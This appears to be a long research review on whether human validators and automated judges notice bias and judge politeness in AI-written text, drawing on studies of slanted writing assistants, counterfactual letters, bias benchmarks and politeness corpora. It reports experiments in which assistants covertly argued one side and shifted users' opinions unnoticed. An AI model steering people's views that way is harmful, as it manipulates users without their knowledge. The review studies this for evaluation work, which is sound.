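Researchers can test whether people notice faults unprompted by planting a fault in an answer and asking which answer people prefer, without asking about the fault. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, planted faults to study four weaknesses in human and model judges: overlooking misinformation, gender bias, deferring to apparent authority and preferring attractive presentation. The design needs no answer key because it measures whether an answer wins fewer votes when a fault, such as a sexist remark, is added.

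Chen and colleagues ran thousands of such evaluations and found both people and models vulnerable to varying degrees, including the best models of the time, which are now outdated. Their method shows whether a fault affects the verdict, which isn't quite the same as whether anyone notices it. A reader may notice and dislike a sexist remark but still prefer the answer because its facts are better. A company that validates its automated judge on overall preferences should expect the same ambiguity.

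Experiments on writing with a slanted assistant address the question more directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three quarters of a second. For half of these writers, the model had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. Participants could accept the suggestions, ignore them or ask for new ones.

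Afterwards, the writers said how much they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed. Of those who held the opposite opinion, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed.

People who were asked to look for the slant saw it easily, while people who were busy writing mostly did not remark on it in the same kind of text. Jakesch and colleagues recruited 500 other people to label single sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When two of them labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. They also labelled a sample of the assistant's suggestions, and classed 86% of the complete sentences as supporting the side the model was told to support.

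The comparison is inexact because recognising which side one sentence takes is easier than noticing that a series of sentences takes the same side. When the model only finished a sentence that the writer had begun, 62% of the results supported the intended side, so the slant that writers saw was milder than 86% suggests. The survey question was also poorly suited to this purpose because it combined "reasonable" and "balanced", and someone might find a suggestion one-sided but reasonable. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The true rate of noticing is therefore probably higher than 10% and 30%, though these problems seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

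Later work found much the same with other topics. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, most of whom were unaware of the bias in the suggestions. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The work was published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

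*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of why writers notice so little, based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, often starting before they had worked out their own ideas. A suggestion then set the direction, and the writer elaborated on it. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Someone deciding whether a particular sentence is usable has little reason to check whether recent suggestions all leaned the same way.

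These experiments also suggest that bias can do harm without being noticed, since a group in which most people saw nothing wrong was still influenced. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant later said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. The figures are averages, so they don't prove that the people who missed the slant were the ones who changed their minds.

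Validators have an advantage over these writers because their only task is to read. The writing experiments are therefore better evidence about customers than about validators. They still suggest that asking people to rate quality in general draws their attention away from fairness, so they will miss much of the slant they would report if asked about it.

### Noticing the words and calling them biased

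Agreement can also be low because validators judge the same wording differently, even when they all notice it. *Exploring Subjectivity for more Human-Centric Assessment of Social Biases* (Aoyagui, Ferguson and Kuzminykh, 2024) discusses subtle sexism, which involves no slurs and may even sound like a compliment. Suppose the broadband company's model writes to a woman, "Don't worry, our engineer will take care of the complicated part." One validator finds this condescending and another finds it considerate. Both noticed the phrase but disagree about whether it is sexist. A form that records only "biased" or "not biased" makes it look as if one of them missed it.

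Aoyagui and colleagues expect disagreement in such cases and want developers to learn from it. They warn that if a developer picks one interpretation as the truth, a model may seem unbiased when it merely satisfies people who share that interpretation. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own. Their argument could explain a good part of the disagreement over news sentences. It doesn't explain as well why people called suggestions balanced when most of the suggestions argued one side, because "balanced" leaves less room for interpretation there.

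It also doesn't fit easily with the effect of training. If the crowd workers had understood the concept and simply held different opinions, written instructions should have made little difference. Agreement among the trained annotators was much higher, which suggests that at least some of the crowd's disagreement came from different ideas of what "biased" meant. But the trained annotators may have given up a defensible reading of the word for the one in the guidelines.

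To separate noticing from judging, the company could ask validators first to mark any wording that somebody might object to, and then to say whether they object to it themselves. If the validator who found the engineer's message considerate marks the phrase anyway, the two validators disagree about it, and if not, that validator missed it.

The form of the question also matters because readers asked whether a single sentence is biased must decide for themselves how much slant is too much, which they don't have to do when asked which of two texts is more slanted. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) had three annotators compare 2,697 pairs of texts, choosing the one with more persuasive language and rating how much more persuasive it was. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61, several times the crowd workers' value for single news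 sentences.

Persuasive language overlaps with loaded wording, though plenty of persuasion is fair. The pairs also came from models instructed to make a text more or less persuasive, which built in a difference for the annotators to find. So the higher alpha only weakly suggests that comparison helps. It would be worth testing this directly on biased wording by showing validators a reply beside a neutral version.

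### Teaching people to see it

Two sets of experiments suggest that readers can learn to spot biased wording. Both tested people on new text with the teaching aids removed. If so, a developer can train validators who miss such wording.

In 2025 Spinde and five other researchers reported two experiments in which participants first read news with labels that pointed out bias, then classified unlabelled sentences on new topics. Participants who had seen labels written by people outperformed a control group by 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and those who had seen AI-generated labels did so by 0.23. The average reader taught with human labels would therefore outperform about 66% of untaught readers, and the average reader taught with AI labels about 59%. Labels worked whether they marked whole sentences or phrases, but phrase labels that brought in politics made people less accurate.

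Hinterreiter and colleagues compared six visual aids, two of which helped readers notice biased wording. *Bias Highlights* shaded the biased words in grey. *Bias Gauge* showed the percentage of biased words on a partly filled dial divided into low, medium and high. The table gives averages from a later test, which used a different topic and did not include the aids.

| Aid seen earlier | Recall | Precision | d-prime |
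|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 77% | 0.96 |
| Bias Gauge | 38% | 76% | 1.20 |
| Bias Highlights | 37% | 82% | 1.28 |

Both groups found half as many words again as the control group. After adjusting for differences between participants and statements, however, only the highlights produced a statistically significant gain in d-prime, of 0.25 with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.46. Hinterreiter and colleagues suspect that the gauge mainly taught people how many words to mark, which would have lowered their threshold without sharpening their eye. (With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain from the gauge.)

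If the broadband company tells its validators that about 20% of replies are biased, they will probably flag similar numbers of replies and agree with one another somewhat more, even if none of them gets better at recognizing bias. Examples with the biased words marked are more likely to improve that skill. But if the company takes those examples from its own automated judge, validators will also learn the judge's mistakes.

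None of the aids brought readers to expert level. Even after seeing the highlights, people missed more than 60% of the biased words in the key. The visual aids experiment tested people in the same session, so it doesn't show how long the gain lasts. Validators who rate replies for weeks might need reminders.

### The reader's own side

In Hinterreiter and colleagues' experiment, both liberals and conservatives were worse than moderates at telling biased from neutral words when a statement agreed with their own politics. The effects were −0.39 and −0.38 on a standardised scale, about as large as the benefit of the highlights (0.35). Somebody who thinks that union organisers are agitators, for instance, will read "Your repair is late because union agitators walked out" as a plain account of events.

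Liberals rated statements on their own side as more biased overall than moderates did, but were worse at marking the biased words. Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest that familiar phrasing seems natural even to readers who sense that the text as a whole is slanted. The sample contained many more liberals than conservatives, so the results for conservatives are less reliable.

Jakesch and colleagues' study fits the same pattern: 10% of people noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% when it went against it. The study grouped participants by what they remembered, after the writing task, of their earlier opinion of social media. The assistant had slightly shifted that memory, so a few people may be in the wrong group.

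Still, politics explains only part of what a reader notices. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' analysis of d-prime, all the measured factors together (politics, age, gender, education, the visual aid and the statement itself) explained 20% of the variation between scores. Consistent differences between individuals, whatever their cause, accounted for another 22%, and more than half remained unexplained. A company that knows how its validators vote can therefore predict only a little about which biased words they will catch.

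It is hard to say whether liberals or conservatives are better in general at noticing biased wording. Conservatives were less accurate overall in the 2025 labelling experiments, although the teaching worked equally well across the political spectrum. Liberals did better on one of Hinterreiter and colleagues' two measures of accuracy. In the visual aids experiment, accuracy meant agreement with a key written by three media bias researchers, and Hinterreiter and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers' political stances may have affected the key. If the key leans one way, readers who lean the same way will appear better at spotting bias than they are.

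There is less evidence on other kinds of group membership. Men rated the statements as slightly less biased than other participants did. They were also slightly less accurate at marking biased words, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Neither result shows whether people are quicker to notice bias against a group they belong to. Testing that would require a different experiment, such as showing readers aged 30 and 71 the same remark about asking a grandchild to help with the router.

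For now, the political results are a reason to choose validators with different political views. Five validators who share an outlook are likely to overlook the same loaded words, while a mixed panel will usually include someone with an opposing view who may notice them.

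## Bias that appears only when texts are compared

Even a validator who knows the subject and has no political blind spot can't detect unequal treatment from a single text. The reply asking Jamal for proof of purchase looks unfair only when compared with the reply giving Emily a refund form, and the validator rating Jamal's reply may never see Emily's.

### Two hundred reference letters

Suppose managers at the broadband company also use the model to write reference letters. One reads, "Daniel is a brilliant engineer who fixed our worst outage in an afternoon." Another reads, "Maria is a diligent engineer who fixed our worst outage in an afternoon." Both letters praise the candidate, and both may be accurate. A validator asked whether Maria's letter is unfair to women would find nothing to flag if they read it alone.

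Now suppose the company collects 200 letters, 100 about men and 100 about women. "Brilliant" appears in 40 of the men's letters and 15 of the women's, while "diligent" appears in 15 of the men's and 40 of the women's. If the model were equally likely to call men and women brilliant, a gap this large would occur in about one sample in 10,000.

Training wouldn't help validators see this in one letter. Maria's letter lacks the word "brilliant", but so do 60 of the men's. Suppose a validator starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be slanted (at the rates above) or even-handed (using "brilliant" in 27.5% of letters for men and women alike). After reading Maria's letter, that validator should put the chance of a slant at only 54%.

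The pattern across 200 letters doesn't prove that the model caused it, since the managers may have supplied different notes about men and women. To rule this out, the company can have the model write each letter twice, from notes that differ only in the name and pronouns. Researchers call the two versions *counterfactual*, because one shows what the model would have written if the person had belonged to another group.

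One such pair is still weak evidence, because a model's wording varies from run to run. If the two letters in a pair vary independently, the slanted model puts "brilliant" only in the man's letter in 34% of pairs and only in the woman's in 9%. A fair model produces each mismatch in 20% of pairs, so a validator who flags every pair that favours the man will wrongly flag a fair model's output as biased one time in five. The company needs to count the mismatches in both directions over many pairs.

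Reference letters can show bias about the person they describe, while the replies to Emily and Jamal show bias in how the model treats the user. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* warns that a model could pass every test for bias about other people and still give some users worse advice. It recommends that researchers keep the wording of the request identical, signal the user's identity in ways that real users do, and choose what to measure in advance. Choosing in advance matters because two letters can differ in many ways. Someone who tries 20 unrelated measures on a fair model has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the usual 5% level.

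### People comparing summaries

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, built a benchmark of about 400 questions that they ask repeatedly, changing only the user's sex, race or religion. In one, the user requests an email proposing how three founders should split a start-up's shares. For a male founder, xAI's Grok 4 proposed that he take 40% and have the final say on key decisions, but for a female founder it proposed equal shares of 33% and a role centred on team building and investor relations. A validator who saw only the woman's email might well consider its equal split fair.

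An automated judge (GPT-5 mini) read three answers for each group together and scored the bias from 1 to 5. To check the judge, Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people online. The full answers were often a page long, so participants read summaries written by another model, GPT-5.2, with about six matching bullet points per group. Each person rated 15 questions, and three people rated each question.

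Each survey also showed one summary twice, labelled "female" and "male", and 26 of the 75 participants did not say that the two were the same. Staab and colleagues excluded them and two others who gave nearly constant scores, which left 47. The remaining participants' average bias scores rose with the judge's, but were higher than the judge's where it gave low scores and slightly lower where it gave high ones. Participants also differed from one another about as much as they differed from the judge.

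Staab and colleagues conclude that the judge captures the overall trend in how people perceive bias. This is reasonable for averages over many questions, but it gives less support to the judge's verdict on any single question. When at least two people rated the same question, the standard deviation of their scores averaged 0.8 points, so two raters typically differed by a point or more.

Because of the exclusions, the result applies only to validators who passed the screening. More than a third of the people recruited reported a difference between identical texts, and a company that skipped this check would have kept their ratings. Some probably clicked without reading. Others may have expected a difference because the instructions said that the questions concerned differences between answers and "connected bias".

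A single check also misses some careless people, because someone who picks at random from five options passes one time in five. If all 26 who failed were guessing, six or seven other guessers probably passed and stayed in the analysis. They would have narrowed the range of the human averages, since random scores average 3 whatever score the judge gives. Errors by the judge could have the same effect, because Staab and colleagues chose questions partly by the judge's scores, and some of the highest scores will be too high. The narrower range is therefore weak evidence that people are less sensitive to bias than the judge.

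Staab and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the summaries lost some of the full answers' tone. They had told GPT-5.2 to prefer concrete facts to "superficial tone", but also to mention clear differences in style. Yet a change of tone was among the most common biases they found in the models' answers. A summary written under these instructions could easily omit the difference between "brilliant" and "diligent".

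In other respects the summaries made the task easier. GPT-5.2 had instructions to look for differences before writing, such as who got more responsibility, and to line up the bullet points by theme. Some bullet points state the comparison directly. In an example about projects that might earn the user a promotion, the summary for a Black user calls the advice "more prescriptive and identity-forward". Participants therefore mostly judged differences that a model had already found, and the experiment can't show whether they would have found them in the full answers.

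### Skewed sets of faces

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people notice a skewed pattern when they can see many items together. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 769 participants in total and used photographs of faces, not text.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes experiments in which participants saw a prototype system for recognising facial expressions, along with images used to train it. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second tested sets that left out a racial group, such as one with only white faces for both emotions. The third compared five sets: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white, all Black, and one in which race and emotion were unrelated.

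The researchers then asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants reported no bias. Participants were more likely to perceive bias when the system read white faces correctly but misread Black ones.

The third experiment recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to report bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. They may have been reacting to a negative portrayal of their own group rather than spotting skewed data in general.

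Like the photographs, each reference letter is unremarkable alone, and the bias appears only in the pattern across them. Giving a validator all 200 letters may not be enough to reveal that pattern. Race is often apparent at a glance in a photograph, but a validator reading the letters would have to remember which adjectives went with which names.

But the results don't measure how many validators would miss a pattern in text. The participants weren't told to check the images for skew, and they answered a question about the system. Some may have noticed that the happy faces were white without realising that this could make the system treat people unequally. The difference between Black and white participants is a reason to include validators from groups that the model might portray badly, but researchers would need to test whether the same difference appears with letters.

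People respond to information about a dataset's make-up when something draws their attention to it. In an earlier experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) found that cues about racial diversity, in the training data or among the people who labelled it, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. The company could likewise count the adjectives for its validators to draw their attention to the pattern.

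But counts can mislead when they show only one outcome. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judge the same decisions differently depending on whether they see who was accepted or who was rejected. People expect equal numbers from each group in the list they see and overlook what they could infer about the other list. Suppose 90 men and 30 women ask the company for refunds, and a third of each group get one. The list of refunds has 30 men and 10 women, which looks like favouritism towards men. The list of refusals has 60 men and 20 women, which looks like harshness towards men. Validators need to see the refund rates, which are equal for both groups.

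### Rating texts separately and comparing the scores

Validators can rate each text separately for an ordinary quality, such as warmth, and the researcher can then compare the averages. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, did this with replies to jokes. They gave five models a joke, a profile of the person telling it and a profile of the listener, and had each model write the listener's reply. The profiles covered ten traits, including sex, race and wealth. In half the cases a conventionally privileged person told the joke to a marginalised one, and in the other half they swapped roles.

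Human annotators read 400 of these replies, based on 10 jokes, and rated how well the listener had taken the joke. The average was 2.36 out of 5 when the speaker was privileged and 3.14 when the speaker was marginalised, a gap of 0.78. A listener may laugh at a joke or object to it, and neither reply looks like evidence of bias on its own. The asymmetry appears only when the averages are compared, so the ratings can show it even if no annotator notices it.

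Two automated judges, Llama 3 and GPT-4o (both now old models), rated the same replies. The gap was 0.70 in Llama 3's ratings and 1.16 in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o agreed well with people on individual replies (a weighted kappa of 0.85), but its gap was about 50% larger than the human gap. A high kappa doesn't guarantee that a judge's gap matches the human gap, so a company that wants to measure unequal treatment should compare the two. These figures are rough because they come from only 10 jokes.

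Part of each gap may come from the raters. The automated judges saw both profiles, and the annotators presumably did too, since they also rated how well each reply fitted the listener's profile. Both may have read the same words differently depending on who was speaking. Models did so in another experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used identical jokes that mentioned no social group. The models labelled the speaker's intent malicious in 46.2% of cases when an able-bodied person was speaking to a disabled one, and in 21.4% when the roles were reversed.

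The company can test its own raters in the same way. It could show half of its validators a reply addressed to Emily and the other half the same reply addressed to Jamal, then have the judge score each version separately. Because the replies are identical except for the name, any consistent difference in the scores must come from the raters.

Unequal treatment isn't always unfair. Kim and colleagues argue that the same joke can mean different things depending on who tells it to whom, so a fair model need not react identically. Staab and colleagues handle justified differences by scoring how relevant the user's group is to the question. When the model answers everyone without refusing, their overall score is

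$$B\left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{A}{5}\right)$$

where $B$ is the strength of the bias, $R$ is the relevance of the group and $A$ is how openly the answer discusses the bias, each from 1 to 5. With $B=4$ and $A=1$, a difference in advice on splitting shares, where sex is irrelevant ($R=1$), scores 2.56. An equally large difference in health advice, where sex may matter a good deal ($R=4$), scores 0.64. Someone still has to decide what is relevant, and validators may disagree about that as much as they do about bias.

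### How comparison can mislead validators

Showing two groups side by side can distort how people judge each individual. *Contrast-Biased Evaluation* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2022) reports experiments in which participants treated information about a person as more typical of that person's group than it was. The distortion disappeared when participants received the information before learning the person's group, or when they could not contrast the groups. If the same happens with reference letters, a validator who sees Maria's letter beside Daniel's may find hers more stereotypically feminine than it is. To avoid this, the company could remove names and pronouns, label the letters A and B, ask which candidate sounds stronger, and match the answers to the names afterwards.

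Some validators may also expect to find discrimination in any pair. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026) separates people's ability to detect discrimination (d-prime) from their tendency to assume that it has occurred (threshold). Telling the two apart requires some fair pairs among the unfair ones. In the study by Staab and colleagues, the identical summaries served as fair pairs, but each participant saw only one. The company should also include fair pairs that differ in harmless ways, because an alert validator will recognise an exact copy as a test.

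### Harms that need no comparison

A sceptic could reply that the worst harms are visible in a single text. An insult hurts the person who receives it whatever the model writes to others, and readers can notice at least some loaded words without a second text. Kim and colleagues had three annotators separately check each of 1,224 candidate jokes for their collection, with no second version of any joke to compare. They kept 737 that all three agreed disparaged a single social group and met the other criteria.

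Even a question designed for comparing replies can produce one that shows bias on its own. In one of the questions by Staab and colleagues, a teacher has asked a parent to repeat themselves several times, and the parent wants a short script for future meetings. For a Hispanic parent, Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote "As a Spanish speaker, I sometimes need help to communicate" and suggested asking for an interpreter. The parent had said nothing about speaking Spanish. A validator can object to that assumption from the request and this reply, without reading the version for a white parent.

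Comparison can also miss faults that a reader would catch in a single reply. If the model blames "union agitators" in its replies to every customer, the replies to Emily and Jamal will match. The table shows which faults each design can reveal.

| Fault | One text | One matched pair | Many matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Union agitators" in replies to everyone | Visible | No difference | No difference |
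| Advice to ask a grandchild for help | Visible | Visible if the customers' ages differ | Shows how much more often older customers get it |
| Refund form for Emily, proof of purchase for Jamal | Not visible | Visible, but may be chance | Visible as a difference in rates |
| "Brilliant" for men, "diligent" for women | Not visible | Easy to dismiss as chance | Visible once someone counts |

Matched pairs also reveal only the differences somebody thought to test, and the results depend on how the text signals a person's group. When Staab and colleagues replaced explicit statements of sex, race or religion with typical names, their scores for biased answers fell by about 40%. The broadband company could find no difference between Emily and Jamal even if its model treats customers who write in dialect worse. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* describes dialect as an underexplored signal of identity.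 A validator reading ordinary replies one at a time might notice the model correcting a customer's grammar, even if nobody had planned a test for it.

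## Whether readers agree on how polite a text is

When two validators disagree about whether a text is polite, it is harder to show that either is mistaken than when they disagree about whether it is biased. A validator who sees nothing wrong with "the regulator has now realised that our prices are fair" can learn from a newspaper that other people dispute whether the prices are fair. No similar fact would settle whether "Send the receipt" is rude, because the main evidence is how people take it.

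Readers will disagree more about some texts than others. Nearly everyone would call an insult rude and a warm thank-you polite, but most of what the broadband company's model writes is neither. How people take these ordinary replies also depends on the situation and the culture. As politeness theory predicts, "Receipt?" is unremarkable between friends, brusque from a manager to a new employee, and worse from a company to a customer who has waited three weeks for a refund. Mehta and colleagues mention that indirect phrases from POLLy, an early program for language learners that generated polite speech, sometimes came across as rude, depending on the cultural setting.

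### The ends and the middle of the scale

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Politeness Corpus, the largest collection of politeness ratings at the time. The researchers gathered requests that Wikipedia editors had left on one another's pages and that users had posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five MTurk workers rated each of nearly 11,000 of these requests, all two sentences long, by moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite".

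The researchers chose raters who lived in the United States, tested how carefully they read, and removed anyone whose ratings looked uniform or random. They also told the raters to imagine that a co-worker had emailed them the request. Having everyone imagine the same relationship probably raised agreement, but it also means the scores measure how polite a request would be from a colleague, which may differ from how polite it seemed to the editor who received it.

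Some people use the whole slider and others stay near the centre, so the researchers standardised each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. They then averaged the five scores for each request and sorted the requests into four equal groups. The table shows how often all five raters put a request on the same side of the slider.

| | Least polite quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most polite quarter |
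|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62% | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Stack Exchange | 37% | 4% | 6% | 46% |

On requests in the middle, all five raters agreed about as often as five tossed coins all land the same way up, which is about 6% of the time. Some of the contrast between quarters arises because the researchers sorted the requests by the same ratings, and when five people split, their average tends to land in the middle. Sorting can't explain the whole contrast, because when Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues replaced the real ratings with randomised ones, all five agreed on fewer than 20% of requests in every quarter.

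The figures for the middle are also hard to interpret because they record only which side of the slider each person chose. Five people who all place a request close to neutral count as disagreeing if some are slightly to the left and others slightly to the right, just as they would if they split between "very impolite" and "very polite". The company could ignore the first kind of disagreement, but the second means the reply will offend some customers.

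Even the most and least polite requests are only fairly easy to judge. If five raters decide independently and each has a 91% chance of choosing the majority's side, they will be unanimous about 62% of the time. With an 82% chance each, they will be unanimous about 37% of the time. The researchers also had three new people rate each request, and compared the new average with the original label for the top and bottom quarters. The new average fell on the opposite side from the original label for 13% of the Wikipedia requests and 19% of the Stack Exchange ones.

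Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues concluded that scores in the middle were less reliable, and they trained and tested their politeness classifier only on the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests. It matched the human labels on 84% of the Wikipedia requests and 78% of the Stack Exchange ones, within three percentage points of the three new raters. The comparison is fair because the raters and the classifier judged the same requests, but it leaves out half of the corpus. A classifier that was right 84% of the time on the outer quarters and no better than chance on the middle half would be right 67% of the time overall.

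Ratings in the corpus also varied with the position of "please". Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence, as in "Could you please say more", scored 0.49 on average, where 0 is the average for all requests. Requests with "please" at the start of a sentence averaged −0.30. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues suggest that an opening "please" usually introduces a direct command, which can make the courtesy seem insincere. The requests also differed in other ways, so the position of "please" may not account for the whole gap. A validator or judge that only checks for "please" would overrate the politeness of "Please send the receipt".

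Their results on power concern how people write when they gain status. Wikipedia editors wrote less politely after winning election as administrators, and Stack Exchange users with high reputations wrote slightly less politely than those with low ones. The study didn't test whether readers judge the same sentence differently when it comes from someone powerful, because every rater imagined a co-worker as the sender. To find out, researchers could show one group a request "from your manager" and another group the same request "from a new colleague".

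### Who does the rating

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) examined whether ratings depend on the rater's background. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations by nearly 1,500 people on four tasks, including rating texts from 1 to 5 for politeness and offensiveness. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), which reuses the data, lists the recorded characteristics as gender, race, age, occupation and education.

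Pei and Jurgens found that an annotator's background influenced decisions across several of the tasks. They argue that on the more subjective tasks, developers should treat such differences as valid differences in view rather than as mistakes. They also compared their annotations with existing datasets and suspect that a demographically skewed group labelled the older data.

A company that recruits its validators from one office risks getting ratings that reflect only one group's views. Suppose 40% of older customers and 10% of younger ones would find a certain reply rude. A majority of three older validators would call it rude 35% of the time, and a majority of three younger ones only 3% of the time. Majority voting widens the gap between the groups in relative terms, and an automated judge calibrated on either panel would reproduce that panel's judgments.

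But a real difference between groups may explain very little of the disagreement between individuals. If two groups of equal size differ by 0.2 points on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in ratings. Most of the disagreement would then remain even if the company recruited only people of the same age and education. A mixed panel won't make validators agree, but it is still worth having because its average represents customers better.

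Demographic differences alone do not establish that a disagreement is valid, since one group might have misunderstood the instructions more often than another. Pei and Jurgens' interpretation is more plausible for politeness than for a task with factual answers, but a developer could check it by asking validators to explain a sample of their ratings.

### Testing a judge on the cases people agree about

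Li and colleagues studied messages written by model agents playing a game of hidden roles. Two researchers sorted 52 messages by politeness strategy, with a kappa of 0.77. The automated judge's kappa was 0.88, but that covers only the 43 messages on which the researchers agreed. Leaving out the disputed messages might make the judge seem more reliable than the people to anyone who compares the two numbers.

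The judge had an easier test, however, because it was scored only on the 43 items where the two researchers agreed. It matched them on 39. On each of the other nine items the researchers disagreed, so the judge could match at most one of them. Over all 52 items, its average agreement with a single researcher must therefore lie between 75% (if it matched neither on any disputed item) and 84% (if it always matched one). The researchers agreed with each other on 83%. The judge may be as good as a person at this task, or somewhat worse, but the figure of 0.88 can't show that it is better.

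Leaving out disputed items makes sense because they have no single answer to score the judge against, but they are unlikely to be a random sample. Both researchers recognised the intended strategy in all 10 of the plain, direct rewrites but in only 10 of the 13 that softened the imposition and 9 of the 13 that hinted. Dropping disputed items therefore probably removes the messages whose politeness is hardest to rate, which the judge will still have to label in use.

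The judge was less consistent on messages it classed as something other than plain and direct. Li and colleagues had it label 1,429 messages from other games three times each and took the majority label. Of the 178 messages in this group, 81 had received different labels on different runs.

The older dataset in which the judge found only 1 of 14 hints comes from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). The judge identified all 31 plain statements in that dataset, but its overall kappa was only 0.59. The texts were replies to someone asking for an opinion of their poem, presentation or similar work, and each scenario gave the speaker's real opinion on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts.

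Li and colleagues suggest that the judge missed hints because, unlike the annotators, it didn't know the speaker's opinion. This is plausible but untested. They could test it by telling the judge how many hearts the speaker had given and seeing whether it then finds the 13 hints it missed. The labels may also be part of the problem. Zhao and Hawkins had two models draft them, then checked every label and corrected those they thought wrong. Where it was unclear whether a word was a politeness marker, they kept the model's label. They acknowledge that other researchers could reasonably have labelled many cases differently.

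Validators who rate courtesy for the broadband company shouldn't see the model's private assessment of a customer's complaint, because the customer never sees it. But validators do need the assessment if the company wants to detect criticism disguised as praise.

Constructing clear examples is another way to avoid the middle of the scale. For the corpus by Mehta and colleagues, a model drafted each prompt to fit one politeness category, and annotators revised it to read as a natural example of that category. The annotators' close agreement shows that people can recognise such examples. Agreement on a random sample of real customer service replies could be much lower, because nobody wrote those replies to illustrate a category.

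### Brevity and informality

Raters might show low agreement on politeness simply because they are careless. A good way to check is to have the same people rate the same texts for something more concrete. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with informality, which is related to politeness but not the same.

Jeong and colleagues study user simulators, which are models that play the part of a customer so that developers can test other models. Simulators tend to write longer and more formal messages than real users. The researchers changed a model's internal activity, at three strengths, to make it write more like a user. Six people then rated each of 200 requests, some from the altered model and some from the unaltered one, on a scale from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and "information pacing", which means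 how far the writer holds back details instead of giving them all at once. The instructions included an example of each extreme.

The researchers measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 when all the raters put the items in the same order and close to 0 when many raters' orders are unrelated. With $m$ raters it corresponds to an average rank correlation between two raters of about

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

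The table includes this conversion for six raters. The last column gives the correlation between the automated judge (GPT-5 mini) and the average of the six human ratings.

| Quality | Kendall's W | Average correlation between two people | Judge with people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.800 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Information pacing | 0.579 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Informality | 0.432 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

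The same people agreed well on brevity, so carelessness can't be the main reason they agreed much less on informality. Brevity is close to something they could count, whereas for informality, one reader may focus on missing capital letters and another on whether the writer says "could you". The requests also differed less in informality than in brevity, which makes any set of raters look less consistent. As the researchers increased the strength of the change, average human scores rose from 2.29 to 4.15 for brevity but only from 2.18 to 3.32 for informality.

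It is tempting to conclude that the judge did badly on informality because people did. Yet people agreed only moderately on information pacing, and the judge still followed their average closely. A calculation points the same way. If two people's ratings correlate at $r$, the averages of two separate panels of $k$ people should correlate at about

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For informality, with $r = 0.32$ and $k = 6$, the reliability of the panel's average is 0.74. A judge that perfectly tracked what readers have in common would correlate with that average at $\sqrt{0.74}$, or about 0.86. The actual judge's correlation was 0.44, so noise in the human ratings explains only part of its low score.

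Another reason may be that the judge gave nearly every message a 1 for informality, so it could barely rank them. Its average stayed between 1.02 and 1.50 on the five-point scale at every strength, while the human average passed 3. The judge's overall correlation with people (0.80 across the three qualities combined) would have hidden this weakness if Jeong and colleagues had reported nothing else. The company should likewise check tone separately from length and clarity, which may be easier for its judge to score.

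### What averaging keeps and what it loses

Human ratings can be useful even when individual raters disagree, because the average of many noisy ratings can be stable. The evidence largely supports this. In the informality ratings, people's average rose at every step as the model became more user-like, from 2.18 to 2.60, 3.00 and 3.32. Each average comes from 300 ratings, so much of the individual disagreement cancels out.

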